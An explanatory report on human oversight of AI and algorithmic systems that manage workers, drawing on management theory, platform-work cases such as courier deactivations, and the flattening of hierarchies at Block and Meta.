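# Human oversight of AI systems that manage large workforces

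## What it means for software to manage people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's job: assigning work and monitoring, evaluating, rewarding and disciplining workers. The term comes from research on ride-hailing apps, which assign trips without a human supervisor, and the practice has since spread well beyond them. An AI manager is a system whose decisions reach workers directly. It can be a simple scoring program or an agent built on a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes ordinary text.

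In a hypothetical case, a courier has delivered meals through the same app for two years. At about two o'clock one morning, the software restricts her account. When she opens the app before the lunch shift, she finds a notice that her access is limited, with no reason given. The help page lists common problems but not hers, and the chat window returns a link to the help page. She has never had a supervisor's name or phone number. She has no way to learn that the software flagged four of her deliveries that week as possibly faked because her phone's location did not match the delivery point. All four customers lived in a new apartment block whose entrance is on a different street from its postal address. A dispatcher who knew the neighbourhood could have resolved the problem in a minute.

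The details are fiction, but real workers tell similar stories. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* collects cases of deactivation, the suspension or closure of a platform worker's account, which ends their access to work. One American worker borrowed money for budget hotels, then moved in with his father. His appeal took three months to succeed. European lawmakers described the same problem in recital 8 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the European Union's law on platform work: people often cannot get an explanation for an automated decision, discuss it with a human contact, or contest it.

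### The five functions

Algorithmic management has no single agreed definition. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues and describes half a dozen rival typologies. One popular scheme has three functions (direction, evaluation and discipline), and another has six. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the term broadly to include any software, with or without AI, that fully or partially automates tasks human managers traditionally did. The disagreement is mostly about how to group the functions. Five functions cover nearly everything on the lists, and the main one left out is recruitment.

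Assigning means deciding who does which task, and when. A ride-hailing app does this each time it sends a driver a pick-up point and a fare. Monitoring means recording how the work goes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Algorithmic Management* gives the example of UPS, which fits its trucks with sensors that track what drivers do. Evaluating means judging the work from that record, as when a delivery platform grades couriers on how fast they accept requests, how long they take to deliver and how customers rate them.

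Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* describes how Uber rewards drivers in Beirut. To hold the top tier of its reward scheme, a driver must complete a high volume of trips over three months while keeping a customer rating above 4.9 out of 5 and cancellations at or below four percent. In return, the driver gets shorter unpaid waits, priority for certain rides and dedicated support. On discipline, a driver in Nairobi told Human Rights Watch that suspensions start at 24 hours, increase to three days and then longer, and eventually become a complete block. The equivalent in conventional employment is Amazon's software, which can generate the paperwork for dismissing a worker who misses productivity targets.

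The software uses the monitoring record to evaluate workers, then uses the evaluation to decide their assignments, pay and access to the app. A small error early in this process can therefore lead to a worker losing their livelihood. In the courier's case, the error was in the location data. Nothing was wrong with the disciplinary step itself, since an app should probably restrict people who fake deliveries.

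Some researchers use a narrower term, "algorithmic control", for monitoring and directing workers. "Management" better describes the whole set of functions, and *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, uses it for that reason. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig work in India, gives a different list of five: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, automatic implementation of decisions, dealing with a system instead of a human, and low transparency. The last three are conditions that make a manager's mistakes hard to fix, rather than managerial functions. A firm could in principle automate all five managerial functions and still explain its decisions and have staff answer workers' phone calls.

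It is harder to say where an AI manager begins, because much workplace software only advises and a person makes the final call. The EU directive avoids the problem by covering systems that "take or support" decisions, which, as Riso and colleagues point out, stops companies from escaping the rules by adding a nominal human. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) offers a more practical test, based on interviews with 16 workers. It classes a system as an assistant if evaluating and overriding its output is a normal part of the job, and as a manager if the organisation expects people to follow the output and to justify any departure from it. By this test, software that only makes recommendations can still be a manager. The test also identifies the conditions that encourage rubber-stamping, which means approving the system's output without judging the case independently.

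### Rules, scores and agents

*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) describes the technology as ranging from rule-based logic to complex machine learning models. Since 2026, that range must also include agents. How a system reaches its decisions matters for oversight because it determines what a person can inspect and what a worker can dispute.

The simplest AI managers run on fixed rules. Someone writes an "if-then" statement, and the program applies it to everyone. For example, a driver who cancels more than four percent of trips loses their status tier. Such a system gives the same answer to the same facts, and an auditor can read the rule. But it will also penalize a driver who cancelled because a passenger frightened her, unless the person who wrote the rule included an exception for such cases.

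Learned scores work differently. Engineers train a model on past records, and the model finds patterns that went along with some outcome, say fraud or late delivery. For each new case it produces a number, often an estimated probability, and somebody picks a threshold above which the firm acts. Nobody wrote down that a mismatch between phone and address means cheating. The model picked it up from cases where it did. An auditor can test a score against thousands of old cases, but may struggle to tell one courier why hers came out high. (The distinction has legal weight too. A policy brief from the OECD notes that the EU's AI Act reaches only some algorithmic management tools, since many are not AI.)

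An agent built on a language model writes to staff in ordinary sentences and decides case by case. It gets a goal, some instructions and access to tools such as email, a calendar or a job board. When a café run by such agents needed a barista, according to Fortune (2026), the lead agent posted the job, screened the resumes, held the phone interviews and made the offers. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reports on a shop in San Francisco managed by Anthropic's model Claude. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) tested 21 language models in the manager's role. Each had to choose whether to give a task to an AI worker or to a human, including cases where the AI was better at the task but the human would enjoy it. No rule settles such cases, so the model has to weigh the quality of the work against the person's enjoyment,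 as a human manager would.

The courier could write to an agent and explain about the entrance. A fixed rule has no input for that explanation, and neither does a score unless an engineer adds one. But an agent that can accept a true story can also accept a false one, and an inspector cannot learn its policy by reading a document. The inspector has to review its messages and decisions, and may also rerun a case, which might produce a different answer.

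In practice, companies combine these types. One delivery company might use fixed rules for its bonus tiers, a learned score for fraud and a language model for the help chat. The chat agent may then be able to discuss the restriction at length but not lift it.

### What a human manager does besides passing on orders

Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager, and a layer is one level of a hierarchy. Suppose a delivery firm has 1,200 couriers. If each dispatcher supervises twelve couriers and each area manager supervises ten dispatchers, the firm needs 100 dispatchers and ten area managers, who report to one director. If software does the dispatching and supervision instead, it has a span of control of 1,200, and the firm can remove the two layers between the director and the couriers, a total of 110 people.

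Those 110 people do more than pass orders down and reports up the organisation chart. If that were all they did, replacing them with software would be a straightforward gain, since software relays messages faster and does not garble them.

Human managers also hear context, much of which never enters a database. A dispatcher might learn that the lift in one building is broken, or that a normally quick courier has a sick child this week. Konjen similarly points out that evaluations based on metrics leave out mentoring, informal leadership and creative work because these are difficult to measure. A manager can learn about such contributions directly, for example by watching someone train newcomers.

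Discretion is the freedom of a worker or supervisor to depart from a rule or instruction when the case calls for it. A dispatcher uses it when saying "never mind the address, I know that building", and a worker uses it when choosing a safer route than the app proposes. Under human managers, rules worked well partly because people knew when to ignore them. Staff interviewed by Lee and colleagues about AI-directed work described their former managers and peers as people they could question, negotiate exceptions with and learn from.

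A fair comparison of software with human managers has to include the faults of human discretion. Some supervisors hold grudges and give the good shifts to their friends. The OECD lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits of handing such decisions to software, and a worker whose dispatcher disliked her might welcome a rule that nobody can bend.

Finally, a manager answers for the result. Lee and colleagues distinguish authority, or who issues the consequential decision, from accountability, or who must justify it, explain it or absorb the consequences. A human boss usually has both. A dispatcher who suspends a courier made the decision and must defend it to the courier and, if it turns out to be mistaken, to her own superior. When a program issues the suspension, it has the authority, but it cannot lose its job or feel embarrassed. The person held accountable may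 be the executive who bought the system, the engineer who chose the threshold or a support worker reading from a script, or there may be no such person.

### Wrong decisions that stay wrong

An oversight failure is a wrong decision by an AI manager that no human notices, or that someone notices but nobody corrects. All managers make mistakes, so we can learn little about whether oversight works from the fact that errors occur. If a staff member had looked at the courier's case at eight in the morning and restored her account before lunch, the software would still have made an error, but oversight would not have failed.

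People may call a decision wrong for different reasons. The courier's restriction was wrong on the facts, and the company would agree if it knew them. A rule that cuts pay for slow deliveries might be harsh but still be what the company intended, in which case the objection is to the company's policy. Other cases fall in between, where the policy is reasonable but nobody foresaw the situation to which the program applied it.

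An AI manager can err by wrongly acting against a worker or by failing to act when a worker needs it to. The restricted account is an example of the first error. Human Rights Watch reports an example of the second from a driver in Nairobi, who said a passenger became hostile and touched her without consent. She locked the doors and drove to a police station, and she says the platform never followed up on her report. In a less serious case, a bicycle courier in Scotland received an order of hot coffee without protective packaging, could not carry it safely, and got no response from the support line.

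With a learned score, the two errors trade off directly. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 50,000 couriers, of whom 500 fake deliveries. Its model flags 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags one percent of the honest couriers. The platform then restricts 450 cheats and 495 honest couriers, so more than half of the people locked out did nothing wrong. It also misses 50 cheats. Raising the threshold would wrongly restrict fewer honest couriers but miss more cheats. Because one system decides for everybody, the wrongful flags are unlikely to be 495 separate accidents. Many may share a cause, such as that apartment block. A shared mistake that one system makes about many workers at once is called a correlated error.

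Failures to act are harder to find than restrictions. A restriction leaves a record with a time and an account number, and it angers someone who has a specific complaint. An ignored report may leave nothing that anyone would think to review. Article 15 of the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty text from the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, provides a right to a review of withheld payments, suspensions, deactivations and terminations, but it does not list unanswered harassment reports.

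An AI manager's decisions can be corrected from above or from below. From above, a reviewer can check a decision before or after it takes effect and override it, replacing the system's output with another. Supervisors can do the same with decisions about their own staff, and auditors can look across thousands of decisions for patterns that no single case would reveal. These checks work only if the people doing them have enough time and information to form a view and enough power to act on it. A reviewer who saw only the fraud score and the location mismatch would probably have confirmed the courier's restriction.

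Oversight from below happens when a worker objects to a decision or appeals it, which means asking somebody to look at it again. She knows what happened at the door, and the reviewer does not. But she has to learn that there was a decision, get some idea of the reason, find out where to write, and be able to afford the wait. A person with authority also has to review the appeal. If the program that restricted a courier's account also processes her appeal, using the same location data, it only repeats the original check.

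So the two routes depend on each other, and whether either works is an empirical question. The report begins with what the theory of hierarchies predicts about lost information, the number of people one boss can manage, discretion, accountability and the capacity to correct errors. It then covers experiments on people who review a machine's decisions and on workers managed by a machine, because in an experiment the researcher can know which decisions were wrong. Surveys and workplace studies come next, followed by court cases, audits and appeal records, which document real errors, but only those that somebody contested or uncovered. The report ends with the few trials in which an AI agent is the boss and then the laws that require a human decision.

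## Theory: information loss and the limits on how many people one boss can manage

Most research on hierarchies, which long predates algorithmic management, starts from the fact that managers have limited time. A large company therefore needs layers of managers, and information can be lost or distorted each time an order or a report passes from one layer to the next. Software is far less limited by time, so it might remove the need for these layers and avoid the losses between them. Whether it can depends on what limits human managers, and theorists have given quite different answers.

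### Counting relationships

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to prove that a manager should have no more than four or five subordinates. He did it by counting relationships. A manager with n subordinates has n one-to-one relationships with them. The manager may also deal with each person in the company of any combination of the others, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. Finally, each subordinate has a relationship with every other subordinate. That adds n(n − 1), if A's relationship to B counts separately from B's to A. The total is

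n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Five subordinates give 100 relationships and eight give 1,080. Almost all of the growth comes from the groups, which account for 1,016 of the 1,080.

The obvious criticism of Graicunas is that he counted possible relationships, while managers spend time only on actual ones. Most of those 1,016 groupings will never meet, and some that do will take a minute a month. Herbert Simon objected more broadly that management textbooks advised firms to keep both narrow spans and few layers, even though narrower spans require more layers for a given number of workers.

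Platform couriers rarely work together, so nearly all the group and cross relationships in Graicunas's formula disappear, leaving one relationship per courier. His count therefore gives little reason to think a single program could not manage 1,200 of them. It gives more reason to worry about a program managing a restaurant kitchen, where it matters a great deal who works next to whom.

### What gets lost between layers

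Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, worked out what a firm loses by adding layers of management. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. People in these chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

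Something similar happens in companies as orders go down and reports come up. Williamson also described a second source of loss. An executive who is already busy cannot fully absorb information about new parts of the company, so she ends up knowing less about each part. He called the combined effect control loss. It occurs even when everyone shares the boss's aims, and it gets worse when they do not.

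Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model in a form that needs only three quantities. The first, α, is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The others are the span of control, s, and the number of workers at the bottom, N. Put one person at the top, s people below her, s² below them, and so on. With n layers, the bottom one holds s^(n−1) people. Setting that equal to N gives

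n = log_s N + 1

There are n − 1 links between n layers. If each link preserves a fraction α and nobody repairs the damage later, the fraction of the top's intentions that survives to the bottom is

A = α^(n−1)

and control loss is 1 − A.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 workers and an α of 0.9. With a span of 10 there are four links, and A is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. With a span of 100 there are two links, and A rises to 0.81. If software replaces the whole chain with a single link, A is that link's own α. At 0.95 the software does better than both human arrangements, but at 0.6 it does worse than either. So we can't tell how removing layers has affected control without knowing how much of the executive's intentions the software carries out.

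Williamson used the model to explain why firms stop growing. As an invented example, suppose a worker who does exactly what the top boss wants earns the firm $100 a day, and each worker costs $60 a day, including a share of the managers' pay. Each boss manages 10 people, and α is 0.9. A firm with 1,000 workers gets $72.90 from each and makes $12,900 a day. With 10,000 workers, it gets $65.61 from each and makes $56,100. With 100,000, it gets only $59.05 from each, less than each one costs. With a single AI link whose α is 0.8, the firm would get $80 from each worker at any size, and this particular limit on growth would disappear.

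The comparison between spans of 10 and 100 unfairly favored the wide span because it held α at 0.9. A manager with a 40-hour week can give ten subordinates four hours each, but a hundred subordinates only 24 minutes each. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that control over each subordinate probably falls as this time shrinks, so wider spans can help or hurt. In the example, two links give a higher A than four only if α stays above 0.81. If α drops to 0.75, A is 0.56 and the firm would have been better off keeping its layers.

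*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (Keren and Levhari, 1979) models the structure that minimises the combined cost of managers' wages and slow decisions. In the best structure, spans widen toward the bottom, and there is evidence that they do so in business. As delay becomes more important relative to wages, the best spans become more equal, which fits what researchers have seen in armies. Software would do well on both counts because it is quick and has no salary, but the model leaves out the cost of wrong decisions.

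Williamson's argument depends heavily on his assumption that nothing further down the chain repairs a garbled message. The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could correct errors along the way, in which case firms could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. But this seems to overlook that an executive can check the original information by calling a courier or opening the delivery log. Digital records make such checks very easy, and much of the hope that software can replace layers of management depends on them.

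The same two authors simulate a hierarchy in which the quality of communication changes over time, and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a simulation, but they usefully define an uncontrollable organisation as one in which a superior has too little information to diagnose what has gone wrong, and so cannot fix it.

### Unannounced checks

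Some control loss comes from people who understand an order but would rather not carry it out. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, argued that whether this limits a firm's size depends on how it supervises people.

If employees can tell when the boss is watching, they work during those hours and slack off during the rest. A supervisor who slacks off for a tenth of the day also fails to supervise for a tenth of the day, so the people below him can slack off more, and the shortfall grows at each layer, much as in Williamson's formula. Now suppose the checks are random and employees can't predict them. If a day's slacking is worth $20 to an employee and getting caught costs $400, slacking isn't worth it when the chance of a check that day is above five percent. The firm can set up such checks separately at every layer, so the shortfalls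 do not multiply and control loss does not limit how large the firm can grow.

Constant machine monitoring comes close to this condition. A driver whose truck records every stop has no unwatched hours to pick out. The incentive to keep working is at least as strong as with random checks, and the firm can hire more drivers without adding inspectors.

However, this result is about shirking, and it assumes that a check reveals what the employee did. The courier with the restricted account was doing her job, and more frequent checks of her location would only have produced more flags. Such errors also weaken the incentive to work, which depends on how much more likely an employee is to be punished when she slacks than when she works. If the chance is five percent either way, the $400 penalty gives her no reason to work.

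Workers can also learn what the software records, even if it is always recording. A courier who knows that the app logs her speed but not whether she closed the customer's gate has a reason to hurry and leave the gate open.

The proof is in dispute. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write that the result survives only with "brave additional assumptions", and they cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. They are not neutral, because their own thesis is that control loss always prevails eventually. The dispute matters less for AI managers than it did for the firms of 1978, because it concerns whether shirking multiplies across many layers, and a firm that has replaced its middle managers with one program has few layers left.

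### Managers as handlers of exceptions

In all of these theories, managers mainly pass on orders and check that people follow them. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, managers instead solve the problems their subordinates can't. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds on this model and describes how workers deal with routine problems themselves and pass exceptional ones up to someone who knows more. For example, an analyst goes to a manager, and a junior lawyer goes to a partner. This saves the firm from having to teach everybody everything.

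The span of control then depends on how often people need help and how long it takes to give it. Let each worker meet one problem per hour, and let h be the fraction of an hour the manager spends on each problem that comes up to her. A manager who does nothing else can support

span = 1 / (h × share of problems escalated)

If a dispatcher needs 15 minutes per problem (h = 0.25) and couriers escalate 40 percent of their problems, the span is 1 / (0.25 × 0.4), or 10. If training cuts the share they escalate to 20 percent, the span doubles to 20. If a better phone system then halves the dispatcher's time per problem, the span doubles again to 40.

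Software can reduce the share of questions escalated by answering the easy ones. If it cuts that share from 40 percent to 10 percent, and each escalated question takes as long as before, the span rises from 10 to 40. But the questions that still reach the dispatcher are the hard ones, and if each takes half an hour, the span rises only to 20.

A worse problem, at least for oversight, is that the formula counts only the problems that somebody escalates. A problem can go unescalated because the software solved it or because the software failed to detect it. Suppose 10 percent of cases are real exceptions, the software detects a tenth of those, and each takes 15 minutes. The dispatcher's span is now 400, which looks efficient, but nine percent of all cases are exceptions that the software is treating as routine, as it did with the courier's case.

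### Models with AI in the hierarchy

In Garicano's formula the span has no upper limit: as h or the escalated share approaches zero, one manager can support any number of people. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, an economic model by a Microsoft researcher, asks what happens if part of the manager's work will not shrink. Each worker takes up a fraction c of the manager's time. AI reduces the routine part of c but leaves a floor, f, which represents consequential decisions that still need a person. With K for the amount of AI the firm has and γ for how well it works,

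c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where c₀ is the fraction before any AI. The span is 1/c. As K grows, c falls toward f, and the span rises toward a ceiling of 1/f.

Suppose each worker initially takes a tenth of a manager's time. The table shows how many workers one manager can oversee as AI use increases, first with no minimum time per worker, and then with a minimum of two percent of the manager's time per worker for decisions that need a person.

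| γK | Span with f = 0 | Span with f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 9 | 100 | 36 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 48 |

The span can grow without limit if there is no floor, but a floor of two percent caps it at 50. With that floor, Farach's formula for layers implies that a firm with 10,000 workers would go from four layers of managers to three, and further AI could not reduce them to two.

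A decision belongs in the floor when work could go in very different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives first. Farach gives the example of a newspaper editor deciding whether to run a contested story. A dismissal seems to fit as well, because a firm cannot try out sacking someone and then compare. The decision must also take time for each worker, as hearing each courier's side of the story does. A task that takes the same time however many workers there are, such as writing the firm's policy on account closures, does not cap the span.

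Even where an AI manager gives every instruction, a person who has to decide each dismissal can oversee only a limited number of workers. Nobody knows how large the floor, f, is. Farach assumes the floor and says the numbers are illustrations. It could reflect missing information, better human judgement, or the wish to have somebody accountable, and the model does not distinguish between these. AI progress could reduce the first two, but the third depends on law and custom. A firm can always lower f by telling people to decide faster, even if they don't have time to think.

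Xu and colleagues find, more surprisingly, that the span, which they define as the ratio of workers to experts, should narrow before it widens. They reason that generative AI makes mistakes that look just like correct answers, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. They consider AI that does a task itself and AI that helps a person do it, and they place each either among the workers or among the experts above them. The span narrows and then widens in all four cases.

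The mechanism is easiest to see where AI takes over routine tasks from workers. A firm with 100 workers and 10 experts has a span of 10. If AI halves the number of workers but the remaining 50 send up as many hard problems as the 100 did, the firm still needs 10 experts, and the span falls to 5. Later, as the AI improves and the firm hires more knowledgeable workers who can check its work, fewer problems go up and the span widens. In the other three cases, the firm starts hiring less knowledgeable workers, who at first need more help from experts. Xu and colleagues conclude that a firm that flattens its hierarchy early may remove its experts when it needs them most.

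In one of the four cases, called a "virtual supervisor", AI answers workers' questions before any human expert does. This is close to an AI manager, although answering questions differs from giving orders and closing accounts. The model also doesn't specify when the turning point comes. AI has improved so quickly that some firms may already be past it, but the theory can't be used to identify them.

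Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the cost of giving each task to a person or to an AI system, including the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to reputation. In their model, AI leads to a flatter hierarchy if the firm can remove a layer without raising this total cost. That is nearly true by definition, so the interesting question is when the condition holds. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully model how exceptional problems move up the hierarchy or how a firm divides decision rights and accountability between people and AI. In Garicano's theory, the layer exists to handle exceptional problems, so a firm that leaves them out of the calculation will tend to find the layer redundant.

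### The case for replacing the hierarchy

On March 31, 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay that takes a far more radical view. They argue that hierarchies exist to route information. They begin with the Roman army, where eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups made a century of eighty men, and about 5,000 men made a legion. A leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large army needs layers, and layers slow everything down. In their account, two thousand years of organisational reform failed to get around this because nothing else could route information well enough, but they think AI now can.

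Block's proposed replacement is a "world model", a continuously updated picture of what the company is doing. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist as records that software can read. Everyone could consult the picture without waiting for a manager to relay it. The company would then need no permanent middle management and only three roles: specialists who build things, people who own a particular problem for a period such as 90 days, and "player-coaches" who do the work themselves while developing others. Block had already cut about 4,000 jobs, some 40 percent of its workforce, in February (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*).

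This is a sensible remedy for the information loss Williamson described. If an executive and an engineer both read the same record, nobody has to relay it between them and risk distorting it. It should work best at a company like Block, where most of the work is text and code. Dorsey and Botha do not claim that software can coach people, and they keep a human role for that.

Their argument is weaker on information that is never recorded. People at what they call the edge of the company, where it deals with the outside world, can sense things the model can't, such as trust, cultural context and "the feeling in a room". They also leave ethical, novel and high-stakes decisions to people, which concedes a good deal, because those decisions amount to Farach's floor. In a conventional firm, a manager might hear over lunch about something an employee sensed but nobody wrote down. The essay explains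 how the world model gives context to people at the edge, but not how such unrecorded observations get back into the model.

Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world", since customers may lie in surveys but a payment is a fact. That is fair, but a payment record can show that a shop stopped using Block's card reader without showing why. Similarly, a courier firm's records can show that a courier stopped accepting orders from one restaurant, which might mean that she is lazy or that the manager there shouts at her.

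The evidence from earlier experiments with flat management is also ambiguous. The essay mentions that Spotify returned to conventional management as it grew and that the shoe retailer Zappos lost many staff after abolishing managers' titles. If those experiments failed because the companies lacked a good way to route information, AI could make the idea work. But they may have failed because somebody has to settle disputes and tell people what to work on. André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour interviewed in *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026), says that flat teams usually end up creating makeshift hierarchies.

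Block is not yet a test of the theory. Dorsey and Botha write that the company is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work. Both also have an interest in the outcome, Dorsey as the chief executive who had just made the cuts and Botha as an investor.

### What flattening has shown so far

American managers have more people reporting to them than they used to. Zillman reports Gallup polling that put the average at 10.9 in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than in 2013. Much of the latest rise comes from a two-point increase in the share of teams with 25 or more people, so the size of an ordinary team may hardly have changed. The figures also cannot show that AI is responsible, since the comparison starts in 2013, long before firms had language models to help their managers.

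Two studies look at AI adoption more directly. In Farach's summary, Ewens and Giroud (2025) found that, in a sample of more than 3,100 American public companies, firms reduced their management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI shifted toward flatter structures with proportionally fewer middle and senior employees. This is better evidence than the Gallup averages, but firms choose when to adopt AI, and pressure to cut costs may lead a firm both to buy software and to remove managers. The 2023 study also mostly concerns AI that predates today's language models. In addition, the number of layers does not show whether the remaining managers know what is going on.

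According to Farach, Bloom and colleagues (2014) found that information technology tends to decentralise firms, while communication technology tends to centralise them. In Garicano's terms, workers decide for themselves when they can look up the answer, but ask the boss when the boss is easy to reach. An AI manager could have either effect, depending on whether the firm uses it to inform couriers or to instruct them.

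The best-known recent experiment with wide spans took place at Meta. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a new applied AI engineering unit would have 50 employees per manager, double the 25 that people in the field usually regard as the upper limit. Spicer told Zillman that the arrangement would "end in tragedy". He expected junior staff to be overlooked, managers to burn out, and the loudest people to take up the remaining attention. He conceded that flat structures suit software engineers better than most workers, and that AI might take over some of a middle manager's work.

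Meta retreated within months. In an internal memo reported by Reuters on June 12, Mark Zuckerberg admitted mistakes in reorganising the workforce around AI. He wrote that the company had noted concerns about managers' widening responsibilities and planned to scale the practice back (*Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era* gives the new cap as about 20 direct reports. In September, Meta began asking some staff in the unit whether they would like to become managers again, according to a Business Insider report based on four people familiar with the matter and cited in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

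Meta had moved roughly 7,000 people into the unit. At 50 people per manager, the unit would need 140 managers, each with 48 minutes a week per person. At 20 per manager, it would need 350, each with two hours a week per person.

The managers at Meta were human, so the episode tests how many people a human can manage and offers little evidence about software that manages 7,000 people itself. The staff might also have been miserable with one manager for every 10 people, because Meta had just laid off a tenth of its workforce and, Tech Brew reports, staff in the unit were more or less conscripted into tedious work producing training data for AI.

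*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, under a related plan called Project OT, explored cutting some teams by up to 60 percent, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. That fits Xu and colleagues' warning about flattening too early, but it is one company, and its agents in 2026 may be a poor guide to the agents of 2027. A similar reversal happened more slowly with computers. Spicer told Zillman that they led firms to remove many middle managers in the 1980s and 1990s, but that firms then grew more complex and hired even more of them.

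Wider spans have a drawback that would not show up quickly in any of these cases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, points out that a boss with twelve subordinates cannot give each as much coaching as a boss with six. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 75 percent of human resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed. If coaching is how junior staff learn to handle exceptions, then Garicano's formula implies that cutting it will eventually lead staff to escalate more problems to managers who have less time for them.

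### Where the loss goes

Together, the theories predict that an AI manager will lose less in relaying instructions, and that the remaining loss will shift to whatever the system does not measure. The α of the AI link can be written as α = m × e, where m is the share of the executive's intentions that the system's data and targets capture, and e is the share of those intentions that the system carries out.

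Software can push e very close to one because it sends every courier the same instruction, however many there are. But suppose m is 0.7, since the executive also wants couriers to be safe and customers to feel well treated, and the system records little about either. If e is 0.99, α is 0.69, barely better than the 0.66 of the four human links, and perfect relaying would raise it only to 0.70. To do much better, the firm has to raise m, for instance by recording where building entrances are or by giving couriers a way to explain what happened.

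If this prediction is right, an AI manager's mistakes would cluster in cases where the deciding fact is missing from its data, and many would be correlated, whereas a chain of human managers would have made scattered ones. Workers would put their effort into what the system counts, and executives would have trouble seeing the problems because their reports draw on the same data as the decisions. If researchers found that the mistakes were mostly scattered, or that workers often received instructions nobody had intended, the theory would have missed something important.

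Agents built on language models might not fit the pattern. They can take in a courier's explanation, which raises m, but they also reword what they pass on, as people do. A firm might have one agent set priorities, a second turn them into plans, a third write the schedule and a fourth send messages to staff. If each agent preserves 95 percent of what it receives, the four together keep about 81 percent of the executive's intentions, about the same as two layers of human managers that each preserve 90 percent.

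## Theory: discretion, accountability and the capacity to correct errors

A firm does better when someone lower down ignores an instruction that is mistaken or doesn't fit the case at hand. In theories of control loss, this still counts as a loss, as does every other departure from the executive's intentions. A dispatcher who tells a courier to disregard a wrong address on the screen adds to control loss as Williamson defined it, but she also gets the meal delivered. If software replaces her, the firm garbles fewer instructions but loses someone who could catch its mistakes.

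### Where discretion goes

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) described government workers who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what each person gets, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He argued that their decisions and routines, and the devices they invent to cope with pressure, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, when a legislature promises support to people who are looking for work, a welfare worker with 200 files decides what counts as looking for work.

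In Lipsky's account, street-level bureaucrats are trained to respond to each individual, but their caseloads make that impossible, so they sort people into types. The sorting is reasonably fair at best, but at worst, he wrote, they give in to "favoritism, stereotyping, and routinizing". He still thought that teaching, nursing, policing and judging needed human judgement, and that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to machines.

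A warehouse supervisor is in much the same position. Suppose company policy is a written warning after three late arrivals in a month. The supervisor knows that the bus company has cut the early service, so she doesn't log the third late arrival of a picker who takes that bus. In her building, the policy now excuses lateness caused by the bus. She can know such things about all her pickers if she has twelve, but if she has eighty she will know them only about the people she talks to, and her friends will get most of the exceptions.

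*Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* criticises Lipsky for setting aside the discretion of senior managers, who can contribute to the confused policies and thin resources that front-line staff must cope with. This criticism matters more when software is introduced, because it may reduce discretion at the front line without reducing it higher up.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers took over decisions from officials at two Dutch public agencies. The officials who awarded student grants used to know most of their applicants, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided he could pay for his own education. The agency brought in computers in the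 mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks just typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

Speeding fines were also automated. A police officer used to stop the car and might let the driver off with a warning. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the licence plate and a central agency's computers send out the fine. Drivers had once been able to get a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not permit this. At first, the notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

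Somebody still had to turn the law into a program by deciding how to define vague terms and which records to link. Bovens and Zouridis argue that these designers inherited the policy-making power that Lipsky had found among front-line officials. In one case, an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules that designers had programmed into the student grant system. Because the program handled every application, their interpretation affected more applicants than a single official's would have.

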